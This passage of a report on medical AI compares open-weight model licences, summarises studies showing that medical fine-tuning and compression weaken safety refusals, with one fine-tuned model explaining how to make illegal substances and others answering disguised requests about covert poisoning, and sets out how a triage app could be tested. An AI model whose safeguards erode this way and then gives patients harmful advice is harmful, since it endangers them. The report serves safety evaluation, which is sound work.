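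Section 4.4 excludes Google's liability to C as far as the law allows, and section 4.5 requires C to indemnify Google. If C's use of the model injures a patient and the patient sues Google, C must pay for Google's defence and any damages, unless the law prohibits this. The clause doesn't cap the amount, and it makes no exception for faults that were already in the weights when C downloaded them. C would be insuring Google against errors that Google was in a better position to find. These clauses divide costs between the two companies, and liability law determines whether they affect an injured patient.

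The terms may be a written agreement, but they would hardly satisfy Article 25(4) of the AI Act, because they offer C none of the information, technical access or help that the article requires.

### Whether the licence is open source

The Decoder calls MedGemma open source, while Faisal describes MedGemma 2 as open-weight rather than open source. The difference matters in Europe because of the AI Act's open-source exemption.

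Some of Google's terms fit the European Commission's conditions. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, and large companies don't need an extra licence. The duty to seek regulatory authorisation could count as a proportionate safety restriction.

The "manufacturer" clause is much harder to justify on those grounds. It protects Google from regulation rather than the public from harm, and it depends on what Google predicts a regulator may think, which is hardly objective. The licence therefore probably fails the conditions, although the Commission has not ruled on it. Google could avoid the problem by using Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that it already applies to Gemma 4.

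If the licence fails, C may have a right to information about the model's capabilities and limits under Article 53, but only if MedGemma 1.5 is large enough to count as a general-purpose model. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on about 4 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 9.6 × 10^22 operations, just below the Commission's threshold of 10^23. The later medical training may have pushed the total over the threshold. Even if C has this right, it would gain little, because Google has already published much of the information.

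### Other open-weight families

Developers of general models also publish cards and licences, which vary widely in their usefulness to a health company. The table compares MedGemma 1.5 with four well-known releases from 2025.

| Release | Results relevant to health | Licence | Terms that matter for a health product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 (Google) | Medical benchmarks; no separate result for medical harm | Google's own | Seek authorisation; "manufacturer" ban; indemnity |
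| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | HealthBench, a test of health conversations | Apache 2.0 | The developer states that the models are not intended for diagnosis or treatment |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Headline scores are for general abilities | Meta's own | No unlicensed medical practice; indemnity; no rights for companies based in the EU |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Headline scores are for general abilities | Apache 2.0 | None specific to health |
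| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Headline scores are for general abilities | MIT | None specific to health |

OpenAI's results are the closest to what C needs. HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic conversations, some of them about whether a person needs emergency care. An AI model marks the answers against criteria that physicians wrote. In its card, OpenAI reports scores of 57.6% for gpt-oss-120b and 42.5% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Each score is the share of available points that the model earned, so C cannot tell from it how many answers were dangerous. OpenAI has published the conversations and criteria, so C can run the same test on any open model.

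For the last three releases, C would have to look beyond the headline scores. General benchmarks such as MMLU include questions on anatomy and clinical knowledge, but the published average mixes them with law, history and other subjects. A developer may also report health tests in a technical report or an appendix, so these tests may have been run even if the headline table omits them. C would have to search again for newer releases, such as the Qwen4 models that Alibaba has already begun to release.

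The Apache and MIT licences are simpler for C than Google's or Meta's. Like those licences, they disclaim all warranties, but they do not make C pay for claims against the developer merely because C used the model. Meta excludes companies based in the EU, which could rule out Llama 4 before C tests it.

### What to ask before building

The table lists what C should find out about any model, with the answers for MedGemma 1.5. The last column lists what C should do if the developer gives no answer or one that does not fit the app.

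| Question | MedGemma 1.5 | Without a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version and settings did the developer test? | Version 1.5.0, at temperature zero for benchmarks | Store one copy and test it with the app's settings |
| Had the model trained on similar questions? | In some cases, such as EHRQA | Write new test cases and keep them private |
| Which prompts produced the scores? | Prompts that Google adjusted by hand | Test with the app's own prompt |
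| Did the tests cover whole conversations? | No | Test conversations in which a warning sign appears late |
| How often did the model give harmful medical advice? | No rate published | Have clinicians write difficult cases and judge the answers |
| Were safety filters on? | No | Test with the app's filters on and off |
| Which languages did the safety tests cover? | Mainly English | Test every language the app offers |
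| Will the developer announce faults and updates? | It publishes release notes but promises no notice | Make one person responsible for checking |
| Does the licence allow this product? | Unclear for automated health decisions | Get a written answer or choose another model |

C should save a dated copy of each document, because developers can edit a model card at any time. It should also record where each answer came from. A test result that the developer has published is evidence. If the developer tested a property but gave no result, did not test it, or did not reply, C should treat the property as untested and test it.

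This may be more work than C can do for every row. C can reduce the work by leaving features out. For instance, if C has no clinicians who can judge answers in Spanish, it can release the app in English only and block the model from replying in other languages, though it would then need to test the block too.

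## Testing again after fine-tuning

A model card describes the weights that the developer tested, and fine-tuning changes those weights. If Company A measured how often its model refuses dangerous requests, that figure does not apply to Company B's fine-tuned version until somebody tests that version.

A company that repeats only a medical exam after fine-tuning can miss a large drop in safety. *SafeTune* (2026) reports on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam benchmark barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused on a general safety benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. It also began to explain how to make illegal substances.

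### Why harmless training data changes behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training text is not malicious. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, such as "I can't help with that", and a small share of the weights, so later training easily disturbs it. Another is that a model behaves safely only within a limited range of weight values, and training for a new task can push it out of that range.

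The content of the training text seems to matter more than the mechanics of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on ordinary questions and answers, none of them about safety. Every trained model complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the original did. When the researchers instead trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, safety declined much less.

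Fine-tuning on medical text can also teach a model unsafe habits directly, because the model learns to imitate faults in the text along with the medicine. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate 100,000 answers to patients in HealthCareMagic-100k, a dataset for training medical models. Only 27.68% were rated relatively safe. They looked for faults including harmful advice and overconfident diagnosis.

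### Three medical models and their general counterparts

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, a paper by Savan Doshi, examines how medical fine-tuning changes the advice that models give patients. Doshi put 200 real patient questions to three general models and three medical ones. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) scored the answers for six kinds of risky language, from 0 for no potential harm to 5 for advice that could kill a patient. "Stop your insulin" scores 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse scores 1. The judges did not score whether an answer was correct.

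The six models had nearly equal mean risk scores, from 1.24 to 1.43, but differed in individual categories. The table shows how much higher or lower each medical model scored than its general counterpart, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

| Kind of language | Mistral-7B → BioMistral | Phi-3.5-mini → OpenBioLLM | Llama 3.1 8B → Med42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident claims | +0.195* | +0.255* | −0.093 |
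| Doses | −0.083 | −0.169* | −0.125* |
| High-risk medicines, such as insulin | −0.154* | −0.086* | +0.020 |
| How urgently to seek care | −0.155* | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| Starting, stopping or changing treatment | −0.034 | −0.029 | +0.032 |
| Drugs not to combine | −0.009 | +0.005 | −0.002 |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM made more overconfident claims, but Med42 did not. Doshi suggests that the training method explains the difference. The first two models were trained on large amounts of biomedical text, which may have taught them a confident style, while Med42 was trained on clinical instructions and replies. This explanation is plausible, but three pairs of models are too few to establish it.

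A lower score is not always an improvement, because the judges also gave points to correct warnings. When asked whether a migraine can last for days, Phi-3.5-mini answered that one lasting more than 72 hours is an emergency, and the judges scored its language about urgency at 3.7. OpenBioLLM left out the warning and scored 0. For Company C's triage app, OpenBioLLM's answer is worse. BioMistral's lower score for urgency could therefore mean less bad advice, fewer useful warnings, or both. Med42's lower score for doses looks more like an improvement. When a patient asked about stopping Prozac, Llama 3.1 gave a schedule for reducing the dose, while Med42 advised consulting a clinician and warned against stopping abruptly.

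The study tested only small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and clinicians had not yet checked the scoring. The judges also agreed poorly on high-risk medicines (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and on overconfident claims (0.31), which the main finding depends on. Somewhat reassuringly, two of the three judges found a significant increase in overconfidence in each of the two pairs, and a different judge dissented each time.

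Some pairs also don't compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Phi-3.5-mini is a Microsoft model, but OpenBioLLM's developers started from Meta's Llama 3, so the increase of 0.255 may partly reflect the difference between those two models. Med42 also comes from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. Company B can avoid this problem because it knows exactly which weights it started from.

### Why the studies disagree

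Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when they tested whether models refuse dangerous requests. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, they wrote 1,100 such requests, many disguised as clinical or forensic questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal doses. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical version of the same model, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%. But another medical version did so for only 4.8%, so medical training does not always do this much damage.

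*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found the opposite for UltraMedical. The study compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts on 270 harmful commands to a hospital robot. The UltraMedical models committed fewer violations than their general counterparts. Across all 14 pairs, medical training had no significant effect, and half of the medical models did better.

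The difference between the tasks probably explains the contradiction. In conversation, the original Llama model refused almost every dangerous request, so further training could hardly improve it. In the robot test, every Llama model had a violation rate above 60%, which left much more room for improvement. The robot researchers also cite evidence that models which reliably refuse dangerous requests in conversation often comply when they have to write structured commands. B therefore has to test its model in the format that product makers will use.

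Most people who use a triage app sincerely want medical help, so tests that simulate such patients matter more than tests with malicious requests. C. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, compared Qwen3-8B with a medically trained version of it. In one test, the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, for instance by denying any drinking despite laboratory signs of alcohol-related liver disease. The original model abandoned 27% of its initially correct judgements, and the medical version abandoned 50%. The second figure is only 14 of 28 cases, so chance may account for part of the gap. But patients who use a triage app will often play down their symptoms, and a test with tidy case summaries would not reveal this weakness.

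Larger models can also become less safe after medical training. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations, where a higher score means a safer model. Medical training lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of the larger Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85.

The same 32-billion-parameter model improved when Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained it for safety in *SafeMed-R1*. They first trained it on clinical reasoning, safety and ethics, using material that 160 physicians reviewed. They then rewarded it for safe answers to about 10,000 adversarial questions.

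| Test | Qwen3-32B | After the first stage | SafeMed-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (average, %) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| MedSafety (higher is better) | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| MedEthics (higher is better) | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| MedSafetyBench (mean harm, lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The large gains on MedSafety and MedEthics probably overstate the improvement, because those tests cover the same nine safety topics and eleven ethics topics as the training material. MedSafetyBench is better evidence because it comes from other researchers. The improvement on that test is small, partly because the original model was already close to the lowest possible score of 1.

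Training content therefore explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues report that UltraMedical's developers trained it on medical text without explicit safety constraints, whereas Ding and colleagues made safety a goal of the training.

The choice of baseline explains some of the rest. Li and colleagues describe Aloe, another medical model, as a case where training improved safety, because its unsafe answers fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. But the 59.7% is for the raw Llama 3.1 model, before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Meta's finished version gave unsafe answers only 1.6% of the time. Aloe's developers did improve the model they started from, but a product maker choosing between Aloe and Meta's finished model would find Aloe far less safe on this test.

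### Compressed and merged versions

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model can run on a smaller computer. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. Eight-bit compression made little difference to exam scores. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MedQA exam hardly changed (59.6% to 58.9%), but its refusals of harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. Its score on emergency questions fell by about a quarter, but there were only 19 of these questions and the model graded its own answers.

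Some of the exam results are hard to trust. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.8% on a four-option exam where guessing would give 25%, which suggests a fault in the test setup. Compression also does not always weaken safeguards. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites research in which it sometimes made a model refuse more often. B cannot predict whether compression will weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards, so it has to test each compressed file it releases.

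Fine-tuning and compression can also distort a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer. C might pass a case to a nurse when this number falls below a threshold. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences raises accuracy but inflates confidence. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), UltraMedical was less accurate on medical jargon than the original Llama model, and more overconfident. If C kept the threshold it set for the original model, too few cases would reach the nurse. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends setting such thresholds on the compressed version that will run.

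Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, without further training. *SafeTune* used a form of merging to repair its clinical model. The merge took under five seconds, brought refusals back towards their original level and left medical accuracy essentially unchanged. Merging with a less careful model could also weaken the safeguards. In either case the result is a new set of weights, so the original models' test results do not apply to it.

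### A re-test for Company B

B is best placed to compare the two models. It has A's weights, its own weights and the text it used for fine-tuning, so it can trace a new fault to its cause and retrain. C could also run the comparison, because A's weights are public, but it would not have the training text. If fifty companies build on B's model, one comparison by B could also save each of them from running its own.

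B could proceed as follows:

1. Take the exact version of A's model that it started from. If that was a raw model, also test A's finished version, which product makers might use instead.
2. Give both models the same questions, prompts and settings, and use the same judges.
3. Test knowledge, refusals of harmful requests, unnecessary refusals of harmless ones, doses, advice on urgency, expressions of confidence, and conversations in which patients contradict themselves.
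4. Run each test several times at the temperature that products are likely to use.
5. Compare the results category by category, and then question by question.
6. Repeat the tests after any further training, compression or merging.
7. Publish the results with the weights.

Repeating tests matters because both testing and training involve chance. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%. B therefore has to test the copy it releases, and cannot reuse the results if it retrains the model, even with the same recipe.

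Comparing the two models' answers to each question can reveal faults that don't show up in the total scores. Suppose B asks both models 200 questions that each contain a warning sign, and each model correctly advises emergency care in 180. B's model might still have gained 12 correct answers and lost 12 others. If most of the lost answers concern children, B has found a serious fault.

AI judges can handle most of the marking, but clinicians should check a sample. In Shi and colleagues' study, an AI judge agreed with clinicians 88.8% of the time on whether an answer was safe. B should have clinicians check more of the answers on confidence and high-risk medicines, where Doshi's judges often disagreed. Before testing, B should also decide how large a drop in each category would stop the release, because it will be tempted to excuse a bad result afterwards.

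The published results should include both models' scores, the number of questions, the prompts and settings, examples of failures, and a list of what B did not test. If B releases a 4-bit file as well as the full model, each needs its own results.

### When a "medical" label creates legal duties

The law may not require any of this. If B offers developers a model that has no medical purpose, device law in the United States and the EU does not require B to test it. B's training also falls far below the AI Act's one-third threshold, so B has no documentation duties as a model provider. B may owe C an agreement under Article 25(4) covering information and help, but the article does not require B to compare its model with A's. If B does not run these tests, C will have to.

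This changes if B gives the model a medical purpose. That purpose makes the model a device, whereas medical knowledge alone does not. The table gives the likely effect of different things that B might publish.

| What B publishes | Does it give the model a medical purpose? |
|---|---|
| A name such as "Med-8B" and a list of medical training texts | Probably not by itself |
| Scores on medical exams | Probably not by itself |
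| "Suggests diagnoses to doctors" | Yes in the EU; in the US, yes unless it meets the four criteria for decision support |
| "Tells patients whether they need emergency care" | Yes |

A "for research only" label would mean little if the model came with a tutorial on using it to triage patients. MedGemma is a less clear case, because Google lists triage among the uses that developers might adapt it for. Suggesting what others could build is different from offering a model for that use, but the difference is small if the model's developer also supplies a ready-made triage prompt.

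Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies can also depend on who B is. The regulation covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers could meet that condition, while a few volunteers making the same medical claim might not.

These rules give B a reason to say as little as possible about what its model is for. B may even fear that publishing results on emergencies would make the model look like a triage device. B can probably reduce that risk by reporting a measurement, such as "the model advised emergency care in 180 of 200 test cases", rather than claiming a medical use, such as "safe for triage".

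If B publishes no comparison, C can run one before committing to B's model. If A's original performs just as well in the app, C can use it instead and won't have to investigate B's changes.

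## Testing the finished product before release

Companies A and B can test only their models, so Company C has to test the finished triage app. The work has five steps: analyse the hazards, write a test plan with pass marks, run benchmark and adversarial tests, confirm the results under clinical conditions, and plan for later changes.

C can use the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper as a checklist for much of this testing, though its test elements and study methods are only proposals. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the paper one of the agency's most detailed accounts so far of how it may regulate generative AI products.

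### Starting with the hazards

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, a maker works out how each fault could harm someone and how severe and likely that harm would be. The table gives examples for C's app.

| What could go wrong | Possible harm | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient mentions chest pain late in a conversation, and the app repeats its earlier advice to rest | Untreated heart attack | Fixed rules check every message for warning signs | Conversations in which the warning sign comes late |
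| A parent gives a child's weight in pounds, and the app reads it as kilograms | Overdose | Ordinary code calculates the dose and asks for the unit | Cases with mixed, missing and implausible units |
| A filter blocks a message because it mentions an overdose | No advice in an emergency | The filter shows a fixed emergency message instead of a refusal | Sincere requests for help that contain blocked words |
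| The app retrieves an outdated guideline | Wrong advice on urgency | C removes old documents from the collection | Questions whose correct answer has changed |

C must first look for a design that removes the hazard, then for a protective measure inside the app, and rely on a warning only for the risk that remains. The EU Medical Device Regulation sets the same order. A notice telling patients to call an ambulance if in doubt is a warning, so it is the weakest control C could choose.

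UpDoc's insulin software has a much stronger safeguard. If a patient reports a symptom that the prescribed treatment protocol does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, according to the company's summary in the FDA's (2025) clearance record. C could do the same for complaints it has not tested, such as symptoms after recent surgery.

Clinicians can tell C how severe each harm would be. The likelihood is harder to estimate, because C cannot work out from the weights how often the model will miss a warning sign. C has to start with cautious guesses and replace them with test results.

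### The ten proposed test elements

The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean large-scale, non-clinical tests of the configured device. It proposes ten elements, which Innolitics lists. A maker would choose among them based on its product's purpose and risk.

| Code | Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 | Recognising and escalating emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a case develops; whether it reassures people too readily |
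| S.2 | Staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation, gradual drift off topic, unnecessary refusals |
| S.3 | Uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| E.1 | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| E.2 | Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions; settling on one explanation too early |
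| E.3 | Quantities and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| E.4 | Communication | Clarity for people with little medical knowledge, empathy, coercive language, over-reliance on the device |
| R.1 | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewordings, information in a different order, long conversations |
| R.2 | Performance across patient groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
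| A.1 | Acting independently | Safe planning, errors in other software tools, human approval before irreversible actions |

C's app needs the first nine. It would need A.1 only if it acted on its own advice, for example by booking an appointment or calling an ambulance.

Public benchmarks can cover part of E.1, but C has to write most of the other cases itself. Adversarial testing falls mainly under S.2, where testers try to get the app to act outside its purpose. Sincere patients can be as difficult for a triage app as hostile ones. A man who does not want to go to hospital may insist three times that his chest pain is indigestion, and the app fails if it ends up agreeing with him.

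According to Hall Render, the FDA's proposals would have a maker set the scope of testing, the scoring rules, the expert judges and the pass marks before testing begins. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, by McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), recommends testing a locked version of the model, using the same settings throughout, and clearing its memory between cases so that one patient's story does not influence the advice to the next.

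The FDA also asks whether qualified third parties could hold secret test sets and run part of the assessment. This would reduce the risk that the test questions were in a model's training data. Innolitics adds that a common exam would let reviewers compare scores across products. But a common exam could not cover C's prompts or Hospital D's patients, so C would still need its own test cases.

### What counts as failure

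C's app can fail in two directions on most elements. The table applies four of the elements to the app. The pass marks are illustrations, since the FDA has not proposed any.

| Element | Failure in one direction | Failure in the other | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation (S.1) | Tells a patient with stroke symptoms to wait until morning | Sends a patient with a cold to the emergency department | Escalates at least 99% of emergencies and at most 10% of other cases |
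| Scope (S.2) | Recommends an antibiotic because the patient pleads for one | Refuses to discuss chest pain because the patient also mentions cocaine | No treatment orders in 300 adversarial cases; refuses at most 2% of ordinary questions |
| Dosing arithmetic (E.3) | Gives an overdose | Gives a dose too low to work | No calculation errors |
| Patient groups (R.2) | Misses more emergencies in one group | Sends more people from one group to hospital unnecessarily | Meets both escalation marks in every group |

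The 10% limit on unnecessary escalation may be too high. Suppose patients have 100,000 conversations a month with the app, and 5,000 of them concern real emergencies. An app that just met both marks would correctly escalate 4,950 emergencies and unnecessarily escalate 9,500 other cases. About two in three of the people it sent to hospital would not need to go. C should agree on this limit with Hospital D, whose emergency department would have to see these patients.

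An app that confuses pounds with kilograms can recommend too much medicine or too little. The dose of paracetamol for a child is often 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a child who weighs 22 pounds, or 10 kilograms, should get 150 milligrams. If the app reads the weight as 22 kilograms, it will recommend 330 milligrams, more than twice the right dose. If a child weighs 22 kilograms and the app reads this as 22 pounds, it will recommend less than half of what the child needs.

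A test can realistically require zero errors only if ordinary code, rather than a language model, does the calculation. UpDoc, which uses ordinary code to calculate insulin doses, committed to a zero rate of incorrect unit conversions for future software changes, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. C would still have to test whether its language model passes the right weight and unit to the code.

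Tests of whether a product stays within its scope need to cover whole conversations. The FDA would judge a chat by how it would realistically unfold, because a chatbot that begins by giving general information can drift into telling the patient what to do.

How strict a pass mark should be also depends on who would catch a failure. Aidoc's software for flagging urgent findings on CT scans had to achieve a sensitivity above 80% for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, according to Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*. Clinicians read every scan whether or not the software flags it, so if it misses a case, the patient's scan is still read but isn't moved up the queue. A patient who uses C's app at home has no clinician to catch its mistakes.

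### How many cases are enough

Suppose C tests the app on 300 independent emergencies and it escalates every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. C can calculate the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If C tests 300 cases and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To bound the rate at 0.1%, C needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. At 100,000 conversations a month, a 0.1% failure rate means 100 failures a month. If the rate applies only to the 5,000 emergencies, it means five missed emergencies a month. C therefore has to state which conversations a rate refers to.

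Any failure during the test raises the number of cases that C needs.

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to bound the rate at 1% | Cases needed to bound it at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good products. An app that misses 0.5% of emergencies, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 cases without a miss. C would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures. C must choose the size beforehand, because the 95% figure no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable.

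#### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running 30 cases ten times each is an easy way for C to get 300 answers, but it gives less information than running 300 different cases. If the app gets one description of a stroke wrong, it will probably get it wrong on most of the ten runs. At temperature zero, the repeat runs add almost no information, so C effectively has 30 cases and an upper bound of about 10%.

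Statisticians measure this with the correlation between answers to the same case. With m runs per case and a correlation of r, C divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten runs per case and a correlation of 0.8, C divides 300 answers by 8.2, which is equivalent to about 37 independent cases and raises the upper bound to about 8%. Ten rewordings of one case have a similar but usually milder problem.

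Repeated runs still help find faults that appear only sometimes. If the app mishandles a case on one run in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the fault, while ten runs have a 65% chance. McKinney and colleagues recommend repeated runs for this kind of variation. C should report the number of cases and the number of runs separately.

#### Choosing and marking the cases

The bounds apply only to the kind of cases that C tested. Testing on textbook strokes gives little evidence of how the product handles patients who write "my face feels funny". McKinney and colleagues suggest testing on consecutive real cases, which include the ambiguous ones that a person choosing examples might leave out.

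Small patient groups need enough test cases of their own. If only 30 of 300 test cases come from older patients, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as about 10% even if the product passes every case. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of four groups, C would need about 1,200 cases.

C also needs to keep some cases for a single final test. Suppose it tries 20 versions of its prompt on the same 300 emergencies, and each version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so if the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got it by luck. The real chance is lower because the versions share the same cases, but C could still mistake a lucky score for evidence of safety. The law firm King & Spalding quotes an FDA definition under which developers never show test data to an algorithm during training. C did not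 train a model, but adjusting a prompt to fit the test cases can make its test results misleading in the same way.

Few companies can pay clinicians to read thousands of conversations, so C may want an AI model to mark most of them. The FDA would require an AI judge, like a human one, to be independent of both the product maker and the model developer. This would rule out A's model, and probably B's. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Innolitics has proposed auditing an AI judge against an acceptance rate above 95%. At 95%, a judge could mark 150 of 3,000 cases wrongly, while C is trying to show that there are fewer than three real failures. Clinicians would therefore have to check everything the judge flagged and a large random sample of what it passed.

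### Confirming the results with patients and clinicians

To follow the benchmarks, the FDA proposes five methods of clinical confirmation, which the table lists in order of increasing rigour.

| Method | How C could use it | Main weakness for a triage app |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the app on messages that D's patients sent in the past | The patients cannot answer the app's follow-up questions |
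| Shadow deployment | Run the app beside D's nurse advice service and hide its answers | The nurse decides what to ask next |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors present set cases to the app | Actors may describe symptoms more clearly than frightened patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge the app's advice in real cases | They may see only what the patient typed |
| Prospective study | Let patients use the app and follow what happens to them | Rare failures need a very large study |

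Shadow deployment suits software that reads a scan once and gives a result, but it suits a conversational app less well because much of the app's safety depends on the questions it asks. Testing with actors is a better next step for C, since they can answer those questions without putting anyone at risk.

The FDA says that not every product would need a prospective study. C should still run one, because only real patients can show whether someone who reads "go to hospital now" will go. A nurse could check each piece of advice before the patient acts on it, though this would make it harder to see what patients do by themselves. The study cannot replace the benchmark, because if one conversation in 20 concerns an emergency, C would need 60,000 conversations to observe 3,000 emergencies.

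#### What to compare the app with

For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing a product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether makers should sometimes compare the product with the care patients would get without it.

The choice of comparison can decide whether the app passes. Suppose the app misses 2% of emergencies, D's telephone nurses miss 3%, and patients deciding alone stay at home in 15%. The app does better than the nurses and much better than no advice, but it would fall short of a panel that caught every emergency. If D offers the app in place of its nurse service, the nurses are the fairest comparison.

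An average can also hide the people the app made worse off. The app has harmed someone who would have gone to hospital but stayed at home on its advice, even if it helped ten others. C should count these cases separately.

#### Clinical evaluation in Europe

C's test results can also support the clinical evaluation that the EU Medical Device Regulation requires, but the two schemes do not match exactly.

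| | FDA proposals | EU clinical evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding |
| Scientific link between symptoms and urgency | No separate step; partly under clinical knowledge | C must show it, usually from guidelines and literature |
| Correct processing of what patients type | Benchmarking | Technical performance |
| Benefit to patients in use | Clinical confirmation | Clinical performance |
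| Evidence after release | Monitoring, possibly in exchange for some earlier evidence | A follow-up plan that adds to the earlier evidence |

The FDA gives more detail about problems with language models, such as drift over a long conversation. In Europe, C must devise its own tests for such problems and defend them to a notified body. C must also weigh the app's benefits against its risks, considering the alternatives, so passing a list of tests would not be enough.

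The EU lets a maker use clinical data from an equivalent device only if the maker can show that the two devices have similar technical, biological and clinical characteristics and has sufficient access to the other device's data. Another triage chatbot with a different model or prompt would rarely qualify as equivalent.

### What the published evidence shows

C may find few existing studies that tested similar models on patients. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomised controlled trials. Among records on safety guardrails, 0.71% used such a design.

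The research also lags behind the models. The average time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication grew from about four months to about eighteen (1.33 to 6.08 quarters). Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

Slow trials do not seem to be the main cause. Among studies of model families still receiving new releases, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs, although there were only 22 such trials. The difference was larger for discontinued families, which 62% of randomised trials that named a model had evaluated, compared with 16% of preprints.

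Discontinued models are less of a problem for C than for a company that uses a hosted model. If a trial tested an open-weight model and the researchers reported the version, C can still download that version and build on it. But only half of the randomised trials that named a model family gave enough information to identify the version. Models built for medicine, like B's, made up at most 2.6% of model mentions in any quarter.

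Bin Tareaf and colleagues could calculate the lag for only about half of the records, because they needed the title or abstract to name a model. They also studied published research, so their results do not show how thoroughly companies test products in private.

#### What FDA records disclose about cleared devices

Public FDA records contain little information about the models inside products. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) linked 14 authorised devices to foundation models or related designs as of 1 May 2026, but found the term "foundation model" in only two FDA summaries, both for Aidoc products. For eight of the 14, it inferred the link from press releases, research papers or the product's range of abilities. Some of these inferences are weak. For example, the list includes Paige Prostate, which Innolitics notes predates its maker's foundation model.

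The public may not learn that a product was built on a foundation model until the FDA publishes the record for a later product. Innolitics reports that the summary for Aidoc's earlier aortic dissection software describes only a "deep learning algorithm". In the record for a later Aidoc product, the FDA (2026) published a comparison stating that both products use algorithms fine-tuned from a foundation model.

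| | UpDoc (K253281) | Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage for body CT (K252970) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust insulin under a clinician's protocol | Flags CT scans that may show any of 11 urgent findings |
| Model described in the record | A "Conversation Service"; no language model named | A locked algorithm fine-tuned from a foundation model |
| Testing described | Software, cybersecurity and usability tests; no clinical testing | A retrospective study of scans from six US sites |
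| Published performance | No error rate for the conversation service | Figures such as 98.6% sensitivity for diverticulitis |

The evidence that UpDoc uses language models comes from the company's own announcements. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) connects the June 2026 announcement to clearance K253281. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) expresses less certainty that the announcement and the clearance concern the same version. It cites 2024 news coverage that named GPT-4 and Google models, but the FDA's public record gives no model, version, prompt or temperature.

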